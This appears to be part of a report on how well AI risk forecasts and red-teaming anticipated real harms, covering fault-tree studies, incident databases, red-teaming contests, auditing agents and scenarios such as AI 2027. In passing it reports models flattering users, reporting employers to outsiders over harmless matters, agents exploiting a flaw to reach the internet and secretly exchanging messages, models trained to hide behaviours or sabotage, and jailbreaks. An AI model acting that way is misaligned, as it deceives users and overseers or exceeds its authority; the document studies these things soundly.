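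It is harder to test whether forecasters erred more on order and timing than on kind, because few of them gave dates. There is better evidence on order. Several writers expected a fault to become dangerous in very powerful machines, but it first did damage in weak ones. Cotra, for example, connected approval-seeking with models far more capable than the chatbots that later flattered people. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 incident reports for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. She similarly found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involve single-purpose systems. However, simple systems are far more common than advanced ones, so they could cause most incidents even if each is fairly safe.

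### The car that won't start

One explanation for such gaps is that people give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in a 1978 fault-tree study. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

The researchers showed students a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Some students saw the full version, which had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

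| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First shortened diagram (29 people) | Second shortened diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| **All other problems** | **7.8** | **14.0** | **22.7** |
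| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row adds up what people with the full diagram gave to the removed branches and to "all other problems". On the first shortened diagram, the students should have raised "all other problems" sixfold, but they did not quite double it. They spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. A short list can therefore hide parts of a danger and make the whole danger look smaller.

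Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those with the full diagram put 6 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Those with the first shortened diagram put 21.5 per cent there but should have put 44.1. The mechanics made about 41 per cent of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16 per cent for students given the same diagram, so Slovic and colleagues seem harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

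Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the error. People might not think of the missing causes, might file them under a remaining branch, or might trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The error arose mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to contributed a little, and trust in the diagram did not contribute.

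The experiment explains the mistakes of a list's readers better than those of its writers. Someone who learned about AI accidents from the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably have given too little weight to attackers and propagandists, but Amodei and colleagues had left them out on purpose. The participants were also judging a familiar machine, whereas AI forecasters had to think about failures nobody had yet seen.

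Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts in older industries overlooked possible causes of disaster, and several resemble the misses in AI. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room. Scientists were slow to notice acid rain because its effects built up gradually. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so the average yearly loss grew. AI researchers, like experts in older industries, have found people harder to predict than equipment.

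### Lists of risks and records of harm

Two studies compare expert lists with hundreds of recorded harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) starts with model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face. Only about 2 per cent of the 461,181 cards contained any real information on risk. Most developers whose cards had a risk section had left the template's placeholder text in it.

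The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. They compared all the mentions with 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, which they took to represent researchers' views, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
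| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The rest of the developers' mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44 per cent) or technical faults and limitations (37 per cent). Those two types made up about half of the recorded incidents.

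Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers, who rarely mentioned malicious use. For researchers, the gap on malicious use is only five points, and some of it may arise because people sorted the researchers' risks while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues ran the model on the researchers' risks, it classified as malicious use 32 risks that people had put in other categories. That is about three points, so if the model sorted the incidents the same way, this could account for much of the gap.

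These percentages also measure how much attention a risk received, not whether anyone thought of it. If a list of 100 risks has one entry for voice-cloning fraud, and 40 of the next 100 incidents are voice-cloning frauds, then 1 per cent of the list covers 40 per cent of the incidents. The list's author may have ranked the risk badly but did think of it.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring coverage in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and sorted the harms into 41 types. Only one type, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. Their example is magazines that closed online submissions after AI-written work overwhelmed the editors.

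By that count, earlier lists covered 40 of the 41 types, but this greatly overstates how much was foreseen. One of the two main lists had been tested on incident reports, so it partly described harms that had already happened. Types such as "impersonation/identity theft" are also broad enough to fit events that nobody had pictured. The result suggests that people who write lists seldom miss a whole type of harm, which agrees with the table of six cases.

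Li and colleagues also recorded how each harm arose and who suffered it. The way people used the system contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents, and 198 involved malicious use. Faults in development or testing contributed to 118. The researchers attributed only six to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use, though press reports seldom reveal what a developer had considered.

Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. If both results are right, generative AI has shifted much of the recorded harm from users to bystanders. A forecaster who learned from the older incidents would then wrongly expect most victims to be users.

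### What incident databases over-record and under-record

Both studies depend on public incident databases, which are built largely from news stories. Hoffmann warns that these databases overrepresent events that grab attention or fit a current debate. Li and colleagues give deepfake impersonation as a likely example. If so, malicious use makes up too large a share of the records, and experts appear to have neglected it more than they did.

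Databases under-record harms that companies discover in their own testing, because companies have little reason to publish them. They also miss much of the unauthorised use of AI at work or university, because people hide it. Harms that build up slowly rarely appear, because a database entry normally needs an event. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy use, its effects on education, and AI companions' effects on human relationships.

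The database would therefore record the six cases very unevenly. Fake videos of politicians are easy to record, and so is a death once the family sues, but a feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier produces no single event to report. Because the database is worst at recording economic, social and environmental harm, it can't show whether researchers were wrong to devote 18 per cent of their listed risks to it. Rao and colleagues may be right to call this attention forward-looking, but their data can't confirm it.

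The records also exaggerate some harms. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, Li and colleagues assumed someone had been. In one incident a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

If somebody usually had the missing idea, it matters who was talking to whom. Most of the dated AI predictions Muehlhauser examined came from three sources, which suggests a small circle. Some of the money also came from a small circle. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she wrote about saints, sycophants and schemers, and it published Muehlhauser's check of old predictions. Under a new name, it now employs the former journalist Dylan Matthews, who defends the early forecasters' record.

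That shows how close these people were, but not that funding caused the misses. A grant-maker worried about catastrophe will naturally support people who already study it. To tell whether grants changed what researchers studied, someone would have to compare their work before and after they received the money.

Li and colleagues describe a "widening divide" between people who emphasise existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and people who emphasise harms that AI already causes. This divide largely matches the one between safety and ethics researchers. Li and colleagues favour focusing on present harms, partly because they expect small harms to add up to larger ones, such as harm to democracy.

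Dividing the work is reasonable if each side reads the other's results. In the sycophancy case, anyone who had read both Cotra and Weidinger et al. could have predicted much of what later went wrong.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers explains less about the other cases. Russell, a safety researcher, took up the problem of feeds, and his centre helped fund research on them. People who build software identified prompt injection, so closer cooperation between the two groups might not have revealed it any sooner. OpenAI's staff already knew about the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and more reading would not have given them the authority they needed to stop a test.

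### How the critics did

Ethics researchers made forecasts too. The best-known text is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They argued that a language model strings words together according to probabilities learned from its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They warned that large models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet, can leak private information, and could help extremists mass-produce propaganda.

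Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. She said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Either way, the episode shows that ethics researchers also depended on employers with an interest in what they wrote.

Some of the warnings from Bender and colleagues have held up well. Bias and toxic content account for 27 per cent of the incidents that Rao and colleagues counted, more than any other type, although many of those incidents involve other kinds of AI and some happened before 2021. Bender and colleagues also understood that fluent text would lead people to see a mind behind it, and something close to that happened to users who came to believe a chatbot was conscious. Their warning about propaganda has held up no better than other people's, and incident databases can't show whether their warning about energy was right.

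The 2021 paper underrated how capable the models would become. It questioned whether building ever larger models brought researchers closer to machines that understand language. That view can still be defended as a claim about meaning, but it was a poor guide to what the models would be able to do. Five years later, OpenAI's agents found an unknown security flaw and used it to get onto the internet. The paper did not describe models that take actions, training that rewards flattery, or instructions hidden in emails.

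Other people used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss the technology altogether. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being ridiculed for not regarding GPT-3 as just a stochastic parrot, no different from ELIZA. Even if GPT-3 had been no different, that would have been little reassurance, because people had grown attached to ELIZA.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who were right about election deepfakes, may have misjudged users in a different way. They have argued that safety concerns will keep AI's spread slow in high-stakes work, since hospitals and courts still rely mostly on simple statistical tools. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The project, whose members include Daniel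 Kokotajlo, argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Its members are best known for forecasting AI's capabilities, but here they are forecasting how people will use it, so the pattern in the six cases is not inevitable.

### The defence of the forecasters' record

In 2015 Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and found many people there worried about AI. He wrote that a technology that did not exist was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. *The AI people have been right a lot* is his later article, in which he says he was plainly wrong. Nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but several people he met were open to the idea that AI could become enormously important, and they staked their careers on it over the next decade. He adds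 that at the end of 2024, Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025. They erred mainly by underestimating how much money AI companies would make.

The six cases partly support Matthews. Researchers described reward hacking, sycophancy, failing defences and attacks on a scorer before these caused serious trouble, a better record than their critics usually admit. But someone can be right about how capable AI will become and still be wrong about whom it will hurt. Matthews mainly credits the people he met with taking the prospect of fast progress seriously, and says they disagreed about the dangers.

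He also met several people whose bets were later very successful, including a co-founder of Anthropic, and futurists whose bets failed are easier to forget. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu says that in 2022 he reviewed futurists' predictions and found both their results and their reasoning generally wrong. Luu is not sceptical of AI, and has repeatedly said that people underestimate its ability to replace human workers.

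Another defence is that studying the worst case reflects a priority rather than a forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks one harm has a 90 per cent chance of hurting 10,000 people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million. The expected toll is 9,000 people hurt from the first and a million killed from the second. She can sensibly spend her career on the second while expecting that it will never happen. If only the first harm occurs, that doesn't show that her forecast was wrong or that she overlooked it. The AI Futures Project also rejects setting aside risks because they are speculative or not yet immediate.

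This is a good answer to anyone who treats the absence of a catastrophe as a failed prediction. But the 1 per cent is itself a forecast, and if the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths and she should spend her time on the first harm instead. The six cases can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they include no catastrophe, and even a 1 per cent risk would probably not have produced one in so short a period.

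The defence also does not cover everything that safety researchers wrote. Amodei and colleagues were setting priorities when they left fairness and security to others, but they also made a forecast by playing down the harm that recommendations alone could do. That forecast gave readers a reason to overlook feeds and chatbots.

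## Red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail before others do. Unlike a written list of risks, it can find failures nobody had thought to describe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red teams" to model how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

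### How an exercise is run

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews, describes four steps in most red-teaming exercises on generative AI. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can fix the system and test later ones.

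The organisers first have to decide what to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. The team starts with a harm the product could cause and works backwards to the ways someone might bring it about. A model needs more scrutiny when it summarises patients' records than when it helps a novelist. The team also skips attacks that can't work, such as coded messages sent to a model too small to decode them.

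Microsoft's testers play a particular person, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. In one operation, they played an ordinary user of an image generator and wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Repetition matters because a model gives different answers to the same prompt, so one stereotyped picture is weak evidence of how often the generator produces such pictures.

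Feffer and colleagues examined six published red-teaming exercises from companies and a hacker conference. Some used hand-picked experts as testers, some crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and some language models. Two ran for six or seven months before release, while crowd members typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Detailed instructions steer testers towards what the organisers already fear, but vague ones may produce failures that have little to do with real use.

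All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to cancel a release. Companies proposed or made fixes instead, and often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the fixes worked. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies problems, and the product team has to fix them. The effect of a finding therefore depends on how much authority backs it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

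### Searching with a list and without one

In August 2023, 2,244 people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models misbehave. The organisers' data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, lists 21 tasks, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to invent a law. Participants held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702 of those.

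In 2025 the company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran an even larger contest, which tested AI agents on 44 listed behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts across 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded.

Such contests show how easily known harms occur, and they can reveal new routes to them. But the 2025 contest offered prizes only for the 44 behaviours its organisers had chosen. Testers need to be free to look for anything if they are to find harms or victims that the organisers had not thought of.

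In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say harmful things. They had a short list of example topics but could choose their own. Anthropic did not define "harmful", and the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The freedom helped to some extent. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attempts under 20 headings, "Other" was among the common ones, which suggests the headings had missed something. A small group of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation also surprised the researchers. But the workers mostly chose obvious targets such as discrimination and hate speech. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, because Anthropic paid them by the task. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80 per cent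 of the attempts.

The attacks the workers didn't try are as informative as the ones they found. The models had learned some programming from their training data, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempt to make them write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would say offensive things if asked to play a malevolent character, but the workers didn't try that either.

People also disagreed about how well the attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers reread and rated each of 1,000 conversations. Their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

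DEF CON's organisers dropped the list of tasks in 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented purpose and limits. A panel assessed whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with that documentation.

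Even after the organisers removed their list, most participants still tried to get past the model's safeguards and produce something harmful, as hackers are used to doing. The panel rejected many reports because they contained only one example of a familiar failure rather than evidence of a systematic fault. It began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic fault, but then had to stop paying $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them.

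### A prize for unknown failures

Language models usually improve as developers make them bigger and train them on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize looked for surprises by inviting anyone to find a task on which they get worse instead. According to *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions, explain why the task mattered, and show the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then checked the trend on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3.

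The organizers received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry met the standard for a $20,000 second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence with a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it, perhaps because they had learned the patterns of normal sentences more thoroughly.

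Another winning task was a form of prompt injection, on which models at first got better with size and then got worse. The contest showed that bigger models could be more vulnerable, though it may not have found the problem first, since Willison had named it in September 2022. People free to choose any task had picked one that later mattered a great deal.

Most of the other winning tasks have mattered less. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven recovered in even larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend on all of them. So an open contest can reveal a failure without showing whether it will last.

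The format also limited what entrants could find. Each task needed hundreds of short questions with known correct answers, which works for studying spelling mistakes but not a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

### When one model probes another

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used AI models as testers. With Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes in ordinary language a situation to investigate. An "auditor" model then invents the details, such as a company with emails and software tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores each conversation so that people can read the most worrying ones.

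In one set of tests, the auditor gave models a routine office job and hid evidence of the company's wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Petri's auditor can improvise, but people choose what it tests. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 situations, including some in which a model might encourage a user's delusions. Press reports of chatbots doing this had already appeared, so in this case the testers were adding a known harm.

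One advantage of automated testers is that researchers can measure their coverage by planting faults in a model and counting how many the tester finds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The agent also produced many false leads that a person had to read through.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent then talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A company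 testing a real model would do worse, because it would not know which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

Giving the agent summaries of Petri's conversations slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's standard situations, which mostly offered models a chance to commit serious sabotage. But with the summaries, the agent identified one behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them.

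All these scores concern faults that researchers had imagined well enough to plant. They may say little about a fault that nobody has imagined. Other work suggests that the results also depend on the tester's own habits:

- *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the tested models look safer than they are.
- *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that showing Petri's auditor some real program code sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it drew out.
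- Models can often tell that they are in a test. Anthropic, which has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, says a new add-on runs tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy version of the problem.

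### Is it "security theater"?

Besides the six exercises, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They found little agreement about what "red-teaming" meant. Some teams looked for one specific danger, while others looked for anything "harmful". Testers ranged from experts who had months to non-experts who had half an hour. Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, and far fewer dealt with clearly unacceptable failures, such as leaking private data.

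A regulator therefore learns almost nothing from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues warn that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They want organisers to state in advance which version of the system they are testing, which threat they are testing for and how much risk they would accept, and to state afterwards who will fix the problems the testers found.

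*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system. If a red team had examined OpenAI's organisation this way before July 2026, it might have asked what staff would do if they discovered agents secretly exchanging messages.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and answer it from their experience of more than 80 operations by October 2024. They argue that people misjudge red-teaming when they expect it to work like a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that gives every model a comparable score. A benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined, whereas red-teamers can explore a new ability, define the harm it makes possible, and pass that definition to the people who write benchmarks.

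Microsoft's testers, for example, connected a language model to speech software and built a system that could talk people into a scam. They also posed as users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and worked with psychologists and doctors on how to judge the replies. The paper appeared in January 2025, three months before OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. According to the paper, most safety research assumes a hostile user, although harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user receives it.

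This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to discover harms. Feffer and colleagues largely accept it, since every exercise they studied revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But it doesn't answer their complaint about assurance. Microsoft's team presents five case studies without counting the harms that emerged after its products passed, and says the work of securing AI will never be complete.

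### Estimating what nobody found

A red team that reports 58 failures may have missed 5 more or 500. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for estimating failures when two red teams test the same system without talking to each other.

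Say the first team finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the other failures, its 30 finds are 30 per cent of the total, which must be about 100. As a formula,

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ shared finds = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 remain.

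The estimate depends on the teams being independent. If they think alike, they find the same failures, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. The right-hand column below shows the case where half of the 100 failures appear only after weeks of use and both teams test for an afternoon.

| | Independent teams, all failures within reach | Both teams can reach only half the failures |
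|---|---|---|
| Real number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| First team finds | 40 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 30 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 12 | 24 |
| Different failures found | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated number left | 42 | 4 |
| **Real number left** | **42** | **54** |

The estimate can also be far too high. If the organisers send one team to look for privacy leaks and the other to look for bad medical advice, the teams will share few finds. Chance matters too, since an overlap of 8 instead of 12 would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. Someone also has to decide when two failures are the same. Counting all jailbreaks as one failure increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while counting each wording separately does the reverse.

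Software engineers have used the method for decades to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document or program. Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied it to software designs in 1992. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with real inspection data. They found that no version of the method was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that it could substantially underestimate the number of faults.

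For AI, the estimate is most useful as a warning. A small overlap between the findings of two similar teams is good evidence that much remains to be found, but a large overlap is weak evidence of safety unless the teams differ in background, language and method.

### Short tests and missing people

Red-teaming is best at finding failures that one person can produce and recognise in a short session, such as jailbreaks, leaked secrets, invented laws and some flattery. The organisers' report on DEF CON 2023, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), noted that models tended to agree with a user who sounded sure of a falsehood, and that users could cause this by accident.

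The same report found that models usually matched the hostility of a user's message without adding to it, and warned that this could reinforce the user's view of the world. The contest could not show whether it did, because its conversations averaged 9.4 messages, a tiny fraction of the number exchanged by users in Moore and colleagues' study of delusions. A tester who pretends to be distressed for an hour can't simulate months of coming to believe that a chatbot is alive.

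Red-teaming can also miss harm at scale, because small effects on millions of people, such as those of a social media feed, may involve no single output that a tester would report. It can exaggerate such harm too, because testing whether a model can do something, such as write propaganda, doesn't measure how many people want it done.

Testers also tend to miss what happens to people unlike themselves. Two-thirds of the Anthropic crowdworkers who described their education had a degree, compared with a third of Americans. In a 2026 exercise described by Singapore's media regulator, IMDA (2026), getting a model to reveal protected information took 58 techniques and more than an hour in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. A team that spoke only English would have concluded that the information was fairly safe. The gap varies by language, though. Microsoft found that safety training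 in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

Recruiting more varied testers would help with language, but it would help less with harms to people who never use the system, such as a woman whose face someone else puts into a sexual image. She has no conversation with the system for a tester to imitate, so the exercise covers the harm to her only if a tester thinks to play the person who makes the image.

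## Scenario writing and premortems

A written scenario can follow people and machines over years, including machines that nobody has built yet, whereas red-teamers need a working system and usually test it for hours. A premortem starts from an imagined failure and asks what caused it. Both methods can bring up harms that a list left out, but a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is.

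### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wrote imaginary accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and end, because there was no experience to learn from. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that a scenario draws attention to causes and to the moments when someone could still decide differently. Kahn did not expect any one of his stories to come true.

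Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. As he recalled in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Shell's planners in the early 1970s looked at the oil market from the producing countries' side. Some of those countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to keep oil in the ground. The planners wrote several scenarios for Shell's managers, including one in which prices rose suddenly. When prices jumped in late 1973, the managers had already thought about what they would do.

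Wack believed that scenarios were useless unless they changed how managers pictured the world. The main account of his success is his own, and one company's good experience can't show that scenarios usually help. But his standard for success is sensible, because it depends on whether people prepared, not on whether the story came true.

### One year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, uses scenarios differently. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote what seemed the most plausible account of 2022, assumed it was true, asked what would follow in 2023, and so on for each later year. He told Collier that he mostly asked what the obvious next step would be for technology that already existed.

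In early 2026 he and Collier went through the results.

| Subject | The story written in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Hundreds of millions of people talk to them regularly by 2026 | More than a billion do |
| Money | In 2023 training costs pass $100 million and revenue covers them | Both happened |
| Longer reasoning | By 2025 developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer before answering | Largely right |
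| Agents | Useful AI assistants arrive by 2026 | Largely right |
| How agents learn | By playing games such as Diplomacy | By practising coding, mathematics and web research |
| Chip supply | The shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late |
| US limits on chips for China | A struggle in 2024 | It began in 2022 |
| Propaganda | Partisan AI helps split the internet into separate systems for rival political groups | No such split |

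The essay's best predictions were about what developers would build next. It predicted that models would write "notes to self" before answering, now called chain of thought, and that several models would call on one another and check each other's work. It also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery and then argue about the confusing results.

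Several of the misses had causes outside the software. Chip factories opened later than Kokotajlo expected. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but did not work out that processing the images would be expensive and earn little. He suggested to Collier that his propaganda forecast failed partly because he had assumed a political trend would continue. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left in moderating their sites, and he expected AI to make this moderation more effective and provoke conservatives into building their own sites. Instead, companies moderated less, and some of their leaders supported Donald Trump.

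This is an impressive result for an essay written before ChatGPT, though the forecaster helped to grade it. He admitted that some predictions, including the one about factories, had too few numbers to measure exactly how wrong they were. Scott Alexander was already Kokotajlo's co-author when he wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The essay is also famous because it turned out well. Other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that nobody now discusses, so one success is little evidence of how well the method works in general.

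### How would a chatbot describe itself?

Kokotajlo argues that writing a story forces the writer to deal with questions they could skip in a list of predictions. His best example is a passage on what he called "chatbot class consciousness". When he reached the years in which millions of people talk to chatbots, he realised that users would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings, and that companies would have to decide on an answer. He says he thought of the question only because he had written the story up to that point.

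He predicted that chatbots would at first say embarrassing things, and that companies would then train them to deny having feelings. He expected more interesting answers to replace the denials eventually, because customers would prefer them. The first two steps happened, and the third has happened in part, since companies now give their chatbots quite different characters. But Collier doubted that customer preferences explained much of this, and pointed out that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have chosen their chatbots' characters on principle.

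The passage came close to predicting a harm that most safety researchers overlooked. Some users in Moore and colleagues' study of delusions came to believe that a chatbot was conscious. Kokotajlo had asked what chatbots would say about themselves, and predicted that many users would be dissatisfied with the official answer and look for another. He does not claim to have foreseen that people would post those other answers online and that the answers would enter the training data of later models.

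So the story produced the right question about four years early, which the lists of the time did not. To turn it into a threat model, someone would also have had to ask what such answers might do to a lonely or unwell person.

### How "AI 2027" has held up

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method to tell a much more alarming story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and AI goes from doing all the company's coding to being superintelligent within about a year. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The published version has two endings. Unlike Kahn and Wack, they say their goal is predictive accuracy, though they also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

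An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, but acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The authors marked themselves more harshly. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated the pace of progress on each numerical prediction. Overall, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as forecast. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

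Accuracy varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing real software faults would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting all 15 equally would have given 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category instead, which lowered their own score.

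They also estimated that the leading companies were at most two months apart, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story. The superintelligence writers had made a larger error of the same kind when they pictured one project far ahead of the rest.

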